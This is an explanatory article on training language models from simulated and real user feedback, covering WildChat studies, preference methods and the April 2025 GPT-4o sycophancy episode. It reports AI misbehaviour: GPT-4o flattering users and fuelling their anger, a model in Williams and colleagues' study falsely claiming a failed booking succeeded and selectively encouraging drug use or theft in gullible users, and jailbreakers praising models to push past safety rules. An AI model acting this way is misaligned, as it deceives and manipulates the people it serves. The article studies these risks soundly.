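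The user model behaved quite differently from GPT-4o playing a user. When the assistant suggested changing the subject, the user model kept to its original aim 95% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. When the assistant said it didn't know the answer to the user's question and asked the user for it, the user model stayed in its role 94% of the time, while GPT-4o usually answered it as an assistant would. The user model was also much better at ending conversations where real users had ended them. With GPT-4o as the assistant, success on maths and programming tasks fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user to 57.4% with the user model.

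A lower score for the assistant does not prove that the simulated user is more realistic, since a confusing user would also lower it. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, Naous and colleagues' larger user model scored 62.0, below prompted assistants such as GPT-5.1 (73.5) and DeepSeek-V3.1 (76.0). People scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The user model gave too many order numbers and similar details at once, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It was trained on open-ended chat, so scripted tasks were probably an unfair test of it.

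The prompted assistants had the opposite fault of being too easy to deal with. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and hardly ever sent a short message. The customer-service agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulated users. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent much higher than people did for human-likeness and higher for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower for task success. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn too little about what annoys people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct these faults, some of its behaviour became more human but its overall score fell.

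The people in this comparison were crowdworkers playing customers, so none of them needed the flight or the refund. Actual customers may be angrier or give up sooner, and they also differ from each other. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the worst substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

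A user language model's output has some sincere basis, since the model learned to write stubborn and impatient messages from people who wanted help. But the model is trained to predict what users type, and it blends hundreds of thousands of conversations, so it may reproduce how people complain without showing which reply any one of them would have preferred.

### Testing for a real person's values

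A sceptic can argue that a simulation only repeats what the model has already learned about people. The equation above makes this hard to dispute for simulations based on labels or invented biographies. A real person's records come from outside the model, so they can add information it lacked, but the model might ignore them or use them only to guess the person's type. Plausible reasons in a simulated person's answers do not settle whether this has happened. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes simulated politicians who cited real details of their lives while arguing for positions the real politicians had not taken.

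*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the source of personas by using the same method to create two sets of training data for India. For the first set, language models turned individual people's answers to an international values survey into everyday dilemmas, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The second set was the same size but used Persona Hub's India-related personas. Training on the survey-based data brought a model's answers 18.1% closer to India's profile on a separate study of national cultures, compared with 7.0% for the Persona Hub data. The real answers evidently contained information that the invented personas lacked, though part of the advantage may come from the survey's representative sample.

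These were still not the respondents' own ratings. Someone who tells an interviewer that they would never join an unofficial strike has not considered what to advise a worker whose factory has had two accidents in a month. Much of the difference between countries also disappeared in training. Models trained with DPO for five countries kept about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, while models trained to imitate the preferred replies kept up to 30%.

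The equivalent test for an individual is to swap one person's records for another's. If a simulation of Ana predicts her choices as well from Ben's records as from her own, it has captured nothing specific to Ana. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 32 trained raters. Each rater judged pairs of replies from HH-RLHF for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and could choose A, B or neutral. Raters then watched a replay of their work and explained their decisions aloud. A language model received up to eight of a rater's earlier judgements, with or without the explanations, and predicted new ones.

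In the setup the researchers recommend, which gives the model eight of a rater's judgements and explanations, predictions matched 58% of harmlessness judgements and 56% of helpfulness judgements, up from 48% and 50% with no information about the rater. The explanations helped even though people may partly invent their reasons afterwards, while logs of raters' clicks often made predictions worse. Averaged over all setups, predictions based on a rater's own records were more accurate than those based on other raters' records, by 2.8 percentage points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant, so the records contain some information about the individual.

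He and colleagues consider another test decisive. They looked only at cases where a rater disagreed with the majority, which a prediction based on the majority view would always get wrong. The simulation gave the rater's actual answer about 36% of the time. But random guessing among three options would be right 33% of the time, so this result is much weaker evidence than the swap. A more convincing test would combine the two by checking whether Ana's records predict her disagreements better than Ben's records do.

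The simulation did not significantly outperform a rule that always guesses a rater's most common answer, so it may have learned little more than that some people often choose neutral. The researchers also did not ask raters to judge the same pairs again later, which would have shown how predictable they are. Raters who often disagreed with the others were harder to simulate, so a developer who replaced human raters with simulations of this kind would lose the dissenters' judgements first.

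## Feedback taken from ordinary use

A developer with a working chatbot has less need to simulate users, because real ones react to its replies all day. Some users flatter the chatbot in the hope of a better answer, so the argument for learning from ordinary use holds only if such influences are rarer or weaker than those on paid raters.

Users give several kinds of organic feedback, meaning signals they produce while using a model for their own purposes. A thumbs-up click is easy to count but doesn't show what the user liked. ChatGPT occasionally shows people two replies to their own question and asks which is better, a feature that Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call comparison mode. Edits are more informative, since someone who changes "Hey" to "Dear Ms Ortiz" in a drafted email has shown what they wanted instead, but people often make them in another program where the developer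 can't see them. The most plentiful source is the next message in the conversation, which might contain a correction, a complaint or thanks. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), an early attempt to use these messages, measured satisfaction by simple signs such as their length, whereas researchers now have a language model read them.

### WildChat and LMSYS

Companies seldom publish their users' conversations, so most public research relies on two collections. WildChat's conversations come from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing them. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and rank the answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that WildChat users mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, while LMSYS users mostly came to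 evaluate the models. LMSYS conversations are shorter and contain more edge cases and badly defined tasks.

Someone who asks a chatbot to count the letters in a word usually knows the answer already. If they complain about a wrong count, the complaint is honest, but they were testing the chatbot and didn't need the count. A model trained on the reactions of such users learns what testers reward, even though the feedback comes from real use.

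Liu and colleagues also scored prompts from 0 to 1 for qualities such as being specific and being about a real-world problem. Randomly chosen prompts scored about 0.31 in both collections, but prompts whose answers users went on to praise averaged 0.33 in WildChat and only 0.18 in LMSYS. The examiners therefore have the most influence on the conversations that a developer looking for good replies would be most likely to pick.

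WildChat is also biased, because its users knew their conversations were being collected and so had a reason to ask embarrassing or confidential questions elsewhere.

### How often users give feedback

Four teams have counted feedback in WildChat and got very different results. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for 18 specific signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages into negative, neutral and positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted any message in which the user tried again with new information. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations themselves and counted open complaints, rephrased requests and requests for missing information.

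| Who counted | Complaints and corrections | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 4% of utterances | 1% |
| Peng and colleagues | 17% of follow-ups | 1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 36% of follow-ups | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 92% of follow-ups, including some praise | Rare |

The last figure is so high partly because nearly half of those follow-ups came from the fifth turn or later. Conversations often run long because something isn't working, and Jin and colleagues found that 83% of messages after the fifth turn were new attempts with feedback. All four teams agree that praise is rare, so a model that learns from follow-ups learns mainly from complaints and corrections.

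The same message can count as positive feedback under one definition and negative under another. Suppose a user writes, "Could you say more about the second point?" Liu and colleagues would count this as negative because the user is asking for something the reply lacked. Peng and colleagues would count it as positive because they treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement. The user could have meant either, but models trained under the two definitions would learn opposite lessons about the reply.

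Liu and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4o-mini finds feedback. On short excerpts, it distinguished feedback from other messages with 81% accuracy. On whole conversations, its accuracy fell to 42%, and it found only 36% of the feedback. About 67% of the messages were feedback, so labelling every message as feedback would have been more accurate. Liu and colleagues report a higher accuracy, 55%, for the harder task of separating positive, negative and neutral messages. The two figures can't both be right for the same set of labels, because every correct three-way answer is also a correct two-way answer. Today's far more capable models would probably do better. Shi and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 agreed with expert readers about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But even a better model can't determine what the user meant by the question about the second point if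 the words fit both meanings.

### What users praise

To see what leads to praise, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts followed by praise, 1,000 followed by complaints and 1,000 random ones from each collection, and scored them with software that detects toxic language. In both collections, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers also read examples and found that users tended to praise the model for answering an improper request instead of refusing it. In LMSYS, many of the praised exchanges were jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further.

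A jailbreaker's praise is performed, because they give it to get the reply they want next. A user who asked for an obscene story and says thanks for it may be sincere. Training on either kind of praise teaches a model to comply, so separating them would not remove the problem. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Liu and colleagues found these prompts with the same detector, and in whole conversations only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. Such errors would usually make a real difference look smaller, unless the detector was more likely to mislabel messages as praise in toxic conversations.

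Users rarely benefit from faking a correction, since someone who asks for a shorter reply but wants a longer one will get the shorter one. The teacher in the grid experiments had a similar reason to be honest, because the teacher gained when the learner understood. Exceptions include a tester who writes "Are you sure?" without any doubt and a user who feigns outrage to get past a refusal. But for ordinary requests about length, format or content, the user's self-interest favours honesty, which is not necessarily true of a rater whose pay depends on a client's approval.

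### Turning complaints into better replies

Shi and colleagues used complaints to build the pairs of preferred and rejected replies that DPO requires. GPT-4 identified messages that expressed dissatisfaction, and the replies that provoked them became the rejected ones. GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, for instance precise answers that are not too elementary, and wrote a preferred reply to match. This produced 20,281 pairs. In a second version, the model being trained wrote both replies.

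In such a pair, the user objected to one reply but never saw the one they supposedly prefer. Shi and colleagues also told the model that wrote the new replies to keep them safe, because some users wanted explicit or unfiltered content. On those subjects, the data differ by design from what users asked for.

Training on the GPT-4 version raised the win rate of a small model, Phi 3, from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions on which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. Phi 3 reached 30.5% when the researchers trained it on pairs that GPT-4 had ranked by its own judgement, so most of that gain did not depend on users' complaints. The complaints made more difference on 540 held-out WildChat tasks, where GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Llama 3 model trained on users' complaints in 45.5% of cases and those of one trained on GPT-4's rankings in 38.8%. When GPT-4 also saw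 a summary of what the user had wanted, the figures were 50.8% and 38.0%. Shi and colleagues chose test cases in which the user's wishes were typical, so the result may not hold for people with unusual wishes.

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, added a longer memory of each user. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), begins with a model summarising a person's past conversations as a persona, such as someone who likes statistics and concrete evidence. It then works in one of two ways. With user-guided rewrites, the model revises a reply in the light of the user's complaint, and the revision becomes the preferred reply. With user-based rewards, the model writes 64 replies to a request, a reward model scores them with the persona in view, and the best and worst form a pair. The second way needs no complaint, so it can use requests to which the user never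 responded. Both then use a version of DPO that maximises

log σ(β [log (π(y⁺|x, p) / π₀(y⁺|x, p)) − log (π(y⁻|x, p) / π₀(y⁻|x, p))])

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected replies, x is the conversation, p is the persona, π₀ is the model before training and β controls how sharply the model learns from each pair. Because p appears throughout, the model can learn that a reply suits one person without learning that it suits everyone.

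To test the results, OpenAI's o3 model judged replies to 100 WildChat users' later messages as those users might have.

| Training of the Llama model | Preferred to the original ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites without the user's complaint | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 52.0% |
| Rewards without a persona | 47.9% |
| Rewards with a persona | 51.3% |

Rewriting alone accounts for about 14 of the 19.5 points gained with guided rewrites, and the users' complaints account for fewer than 6. The complaints were also less closely connected to the replies, because Jin and colleagues avoided training on ChatGPT's text by keeping the users' messages and having Llama write new replies between them. If a user had complained that ChatGPT left out a date, for example, the complaint now followed a Llama reply that the user never saw and that might have included the date.

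The method also depends heavily on a filter that discards rewrites a reward model scores below the original. Without the filter, the gain from guided rewrites on this test shrank to 2.5 points. For persona-based scores, Jin and colleagues used a reward model called Athene-RM-8B. Peng and colleagues list Athene among conventional reward models, which developers typically train on large sets of preference pairs. So ratings of the older kind probably helped determine which users' complaints were used.

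Personas also create the risk that a model applies a preference where it doesn't belong. For example, a user who wanted statistics in a market report might get them in a reply about a bereavement. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts inferred about a user were relevant to a new prompt, in 3,973 combinations. They rated the facts relevant about 20% of the time, while language models did so 40–60% of the time.

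### When addressing the complaint makes a model worse

Liu and colleagues found that learning from complaints can backfire. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to 20,000 prompts, then trained two older models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. In one condition GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint and addressed it. In others it answered afresh, either prompts that had led to complaints or random ones. The researchers also tried a method called KTO, which simply encourages replies that users liked and discourages those they disliked. They tested the models on MTBench, 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which are longer and come from the same source as WildChat. GPT-4 marked the answers. These are the results with WildChat data:

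| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on users' reactions | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Fresh replies, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh replies, prompts with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Replies that address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

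Replies that addressed the complaint gave the best scores on MTBench's short, invented questions, but gave lower scores than fresh replies to random prompts on WildBench's questions from real users. Both differences were statistically significant for both models. With LMSYS data, these replies again did significantly worse on WildBench, and on MTBench they raised Vicuna's score but slightly lowered Mistral's.

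The likely reason is that during training the model is given the original request but not the complaint. If a user asked for a chart and later asked for a label on the y-axis, the model learns to label axes without being told, which is usually welcome. But if a user asked for a poem and then wanted it in French, the model learns to answer an English request in French. A sincere complaint from one user can therefore teach the model a bad default for everyone else. Liu and colleagues also suggest that practice at guessing unstated wishes may make a model follow detailed instructions less closely, and WildBench questions contain many such instructions.

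This seems to conflict with the success of guided rewrites at Meta, but Jin and colleagues gave their model a persona, discarded poor rewrites and trained it on rejected replies as well as preferred ones. When they didn't filter out poor rewrites, their gain was small and much closer to what Liu and colleagues found.

### A reward model built from users' reactions

Peng and colleagues used follow-ups to train a reward model, so that it could score new replies that no user had seen. They had a model sort reactions into five levels, dropped the neutral ones and numbered the rest from 1, for an outright rejection, to 4, for clear satisfaction. The resulting dataset has about 186,000 replies. For each reply x, the reward model estimates the chance that the user's reaction y would exceed each level, and adds these up:

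R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three chances are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6. This score is meaningful on its own and can be compared across different questions, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula determines only the differences between replies' scores.

On standard tests, the larger version of this model was better than conventional reward models at ignoring superficial style (69.7% against 62.8% for the best rival on the hardest such test) and slightly better at recognising correct answers. It was only average at predicting which replies people prefer, scoring 62.5% against a range of 59.2% to 64.6%. It predicted WildChat users' satisfaction much better than its rivals, but the same kind of automatic labelling produced both its training data and this test. When Peng and colleagues used it to train a Llama model, the Llama model's average score on six benchmarks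 rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used a conventional reward model.

Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues had a model look for such complaints and correct the labels. It changed about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. With these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But when requests were harmless, its accuracy at preferring helpful answers fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. Most complaints about refusals are probably sincere, but the researchers overrode them because they thought the users were wrong. On this subject, the reward model's values therefore come from the model that checked the labels, not from the chatbot's users.

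### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid sorting messages into praise and complaints. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), compares how a model would answer with and without knowing what the user said next. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the reply, it computes

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

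Here x is the conversation so far, yᵢ is the token, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before it, and o is the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 40% before seeing the objection and 10% after, A is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4. Training then makes the comma less likely. When the next message is unrelated, such as an arithmetic problem, the two probabilities hardly differ and the model learns almost nothing.

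The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from the set that Shi and colleagues had selected, which gave about 50,000 replies with a follow-up. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmark measures, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding questions. When trained on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less on general instructions and lost 0.6 points on the hard questions. The gains did not come from copying the replies in the data, since training Qwen3-4B to imitate those replies, some of them from GPT-3.5, halved its AlpacaEval score.

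Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the method raises the user's own hidden reward under idealised assumptions about users and models. Among them are that the model interprets the user's message correctly and that the message reflects what the user wants. If a jailbreaker praises a harmful answer, the model may take the praise at face value and make such answers more likely. The researchers acknowledge that SDPO does not by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts at manipulation.

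SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. In one experiment, a language model played a user who liked short, casual replies. After 50 exchanges, another model call judged the adapted model's replies better than the original's more than 85% of the time. Because both the user and the judge were models, the experiment does not show that real people give such clear signals.

### Finding the attentive users

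Side-by-side choices need less interpretation than messages, but a user who wants to get on with their work may click either reply. Cai and Li propose to identify such users by drawing the two replies from models of different strength. In their model, a user picks the stronger model's reply with probability

½ + η(p − ½)

where p is the share of people who would prefer that reply and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for careful choice. If p averages 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and one with η = 0.2 about 27 times. An algorithm estimates η for each user from their record of choices, and the developer then discards the least attentive users.

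In Cai and Li's experiments, dropping the bottom fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 percentage points. It made no difference when both replies came from the same model, because careful and careless users then looked alike. The users were simulated, with a reward model making the attentive choices, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on people.

Filtering out users who seem careless may also remove sincere users with uncommon tastes. Someone who reads every word but prefers the weaker model's plainer style might choose the stronger model 27 times in 50 and look careless. Cai and Li's main analysis assumes that the stronger model would win equally often with every user's questions, though they discuss grouping users when this is false. They also suggest rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. If the reward depended on estimated attentiveness,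 users would gain by choosing whichever reply seemed to come from the better model, so ordinary use would have the same problem as paid rating.

### Who judged the gains

People judged very few of these improvements.

| Work | Judged by people | Judged by models or benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Only checks on GPT-4's labels and verdicts | All reported gains |
| Jin and colleagues | Ten people, 50 replies each | Main results |
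| Peng and colleagues | Only checks on samples of data | All reported gains |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | None | All reported gains |
| Cai and Li | None | All reported gains, with simulated users |
| Liu and colleagues | Only labels for feedback | All training results |

The ten people in Jin and colleagues' study preferred the trained models to the original Llama 73–74% of the time. They did not compare the trained models with the one trained on rewrites made without complaints, so their preferences do not show how much the users' feedback contributed. They were also judging replies to other people's messages, so the human part of the evidence for the claim that organic feedback serves users better than outsiders' ratings came from outsiders.

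The benchmark gains have a related weakness. Jin and colleagues raised a model's average on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 using messages that pointed out errors in maths solutions, but those messages came from simulated users. The results from real conversations all draw at least partly on WildChat, so they are not independent of each other.

### The person who asked and the outsider

Cai and Li call users the best experts on replies to their own questions. This is plausible for judging whether a reply gave users what they wanted, but less so for judging whether its facts are right, because people often ask about things they don't know. The fairest test would have the person who needed the answer and an outside rater judge the same reply by the same standard.

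*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) made an early comparison of this general kind. People used four models for five tasks, including crosswords and writing metaphors, which produced 1,015 records of their interactions. Models that scored better on conventional tests did not always serve people better, and the lowest-scoring model sometimes matched or outperformed the others. But users could also rephrase a question or correct the model, and they rated qualities such as enjoyment as well as accuracy, so the result does not isolate the difference between a user and an outsider.

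Many later studies ask outsiders to guess what the user would think. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) notes that in research on chatbots that recommend films or products, crowdworkers or language models often read old transcripts in place of the original user. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of raters read 175 pairs of conversations and judged which system the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed only 47.4% of the time. When two raters disagree, at least one must be wrong about the user, so on average the raters were right at most about 74% of the time, and may have been right much less often.

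Outsiders do poorly at guessing what someone thinks or feels when researchers know the true answer. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had people infer how someone with a given profile would answer, in 300 cases, and found that they often got it wrong. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), readers of online posts tried to name the emotions that the writers had reported. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the writers ranged from 0 to 0.45. Language models did better than the human readers on most emotions. Both studies suggest that a stranger misses much of what a writer has in mind, though neither concerns ratings of chatbot replies.

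Users' own judgments can also be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive, and ten of them repeated the task three days later. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had rated it slightly better. An outsider is unlikely to predict a user's slight preferences more reliably than the user can.

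*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) comes closest to the fair design. People who had taken part in a conversation and others who had only read it answered the same questions about it. But the participants were workers whom the researchers had recruited to chat, so they didn't come to the conversation with a need of their own. None of these studies compares outsiders with people who went to a chatbot because they needed its answer.

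### Users who stay silent

Ordinary users, unlike paid raters, can stay silent when they have no opinion. But the users who give feedback differ from those who don't. Shi and colleagues found two and a half times as many conversations showing dissatisfaction as satisfaction, and warn that their data may represent a dissatisfied minority.

When dissatisfied users give feedback more often than satisfied ones, a minority can look like the majority. Suppose 80% of users like a chatbot's long replies and 20% want shorter ones. If a quarter of the dissatisfied users complain and 2% of the satisfied ones say thanks, then out of 1,000 users the developer hears from 50 who want shorter replies and 16 who like them as they are. About 76% of the feedback favours a change that 80% of users would dislike, although every message is sincere. A developer who knew both rates could correct for them, but silent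 users leave no record of whether they were content, were indifferent or had stopped using the chatbot. Asking a random sample of users would help, but it would interrupt them.

People who talk to a chatbot a lot have more chances to give feedback. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, which makes it possible to build personas but leaves out anyone who visits once. Variety among users seems to matter. Jin and colleagues' method worked better with data from 1,268 people than with the same amount from ten, and Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people.

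Learning that models are trained on their messages may change which users give feedback and how they give it. The people in WildChat were mostly trying to fix the reply in front of them. Jin and colleagues expect users to give more feedback once they know about the training. Those users would also have a new reason to exaggerate. Someone who finds the replies slightly too cautious could call every warning useless, hoping to change the next version of the model as well as the next reply.

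## Whether users' approval is a better guide to values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot at midnight for an angry message to her brother. She likes the draft, clicks thumbs-up and sends it. By morning she regrets it, though her click was sincere. Even if she never regretted it, the message might have hurt her brother, who had no chance to rate it. What she approves of in the moment, what she endorses later, and what is good for her and other people can all differ. A sincere click is direct evidence only of her approval in the moment. The argument for ordinary use needs more than evidence of approval, because its last premise is that the values users express are the ones a model should learn.

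The woman's values need not have changed overnight. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, a proposal for training models on later ratings, point out that people who rate advice straight away are partly rating a prediction. In simplified form, such a rating reflects

V = Σ b(o) U(o)

where U(o) is how good outcome o is by the user's own values and b(o) is how likely the user thinks it is. Suppose she counts an apology from her brother as +1 and a quarrel as −1. If she thinks an apology 80% likely, the message is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to her. If an apology is really only 20% likely, it is worth −0.6. A chatbot can raise V by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic, and training on immediate ratings rewards both. The brother's interests count only as far as she cares about them.

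### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' approval more influence when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as rewards for correctness, safety and pleasing users. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

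OpenAI has not published the weights, but invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and users' clicks score the flattering reply 1.5 points above the candid one. If the clicks have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid reply leads by

(1 − w) − 1.5w = 1 − 2.5w

The answer without flattery leads by 0.5 when w = 0.2 and trails by 0.25 when w = 0.5. Training starts to favour flattery once w passes 0.4, even though neither signal has changed.

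Before the launch, results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

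OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The fuller account, from 2 May, lists changes to the release process. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if an A/B test looked good. OpenAI would also test for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously and consider letting volunteers try some models early. It still described users' clicks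 as often useful.

The case does not prove that the clicks caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis early and reported no test of the same update without the new reward. It also watched user feedback, among other signals, over that weekend, so users may have helped expose the problem as well as create it. The A/B test is stronger evidence against relying on approval, because real users tried the model before its release and their reactions gave OpenAI a reason to launch it.

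Some people dislike flattery, but the ratings may not reflect this. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what users wrote about sycophancy in ChatGPT. Some had stopped confiding in it and used it only for practical tasks, while others valued the validation. If those who stopped confiding in it no longer have personal conversations with it, the ratings of those conversations will come increasingly from users who value the validation.

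### Models trained on simulated approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in simulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training on user feedback could produce behavior much worse than flattery. They trained a small Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly to hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for habits such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage them.

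The model still learned this when only 2% of users rewarded it. The researchers gave those users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model used these cues to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that treated all users alike would lose more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but a model that can tell them apart can gain approval from both groups. An average over all users, such as an A/B test reports, could easily hide this behaviour.

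Two remedies partly failed. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the behaviour. Having another model filter out problematic conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed their users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't measure how common such users are, but they do show that a developer cannot ignore them just because they are rare.

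### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how real users rate conversations that may harm them. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, they mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would disempower the user. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from a week in December 2025.

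A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of potential. Agreeing with a user about a government plot, for example, counted as severe potential for false belief. In a validation set, more than 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, especially because the analysis of approval depends on the line between the adjacent levels "mild" and "moderate". According to Anthropic, severe potential appeared in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions.

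Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They compared the average share of thumbs-up ratings for the whole sample with the share for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and with the share for conversations with signs that the harm had occurred.

| What was at risk | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
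|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Their low ratings fit the idea that people approve of such help until they see what it leads to. But the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed, so the drop in approval partly reflects how the cases were selected.

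The result for beliefs is more worrying. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations favourably, including some who had ended relationships or lost money because of it. They had not recognised the belief as false, so they might have given the same rating if asked again a week later.

These comparisons don't show that users prefer disempowering replies to better ones. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Some people may want to hand decisions over, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They do not count deference as harmful in itself, but it may be unclear from a transcript whether someone who asks "what should I do?" is giving up their judgment or using it.

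### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that compare chatbot replies directly. In one, 804 people read about a conflict and took the side of someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read a chatbot's reply that either supported this person or agreed with Reddit. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a less supportive chatbot.

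In both experiments, people rated the supportive replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the first experiment, they also considered themselves 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. In the second, the figures were 25% and 10%. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and the same general result. Nobody knew who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so greater confidence was not necessarily a mistake. But the supportive chatbot mentioned the other person less often, and that person could miss out on an apology without seeing the conversation.

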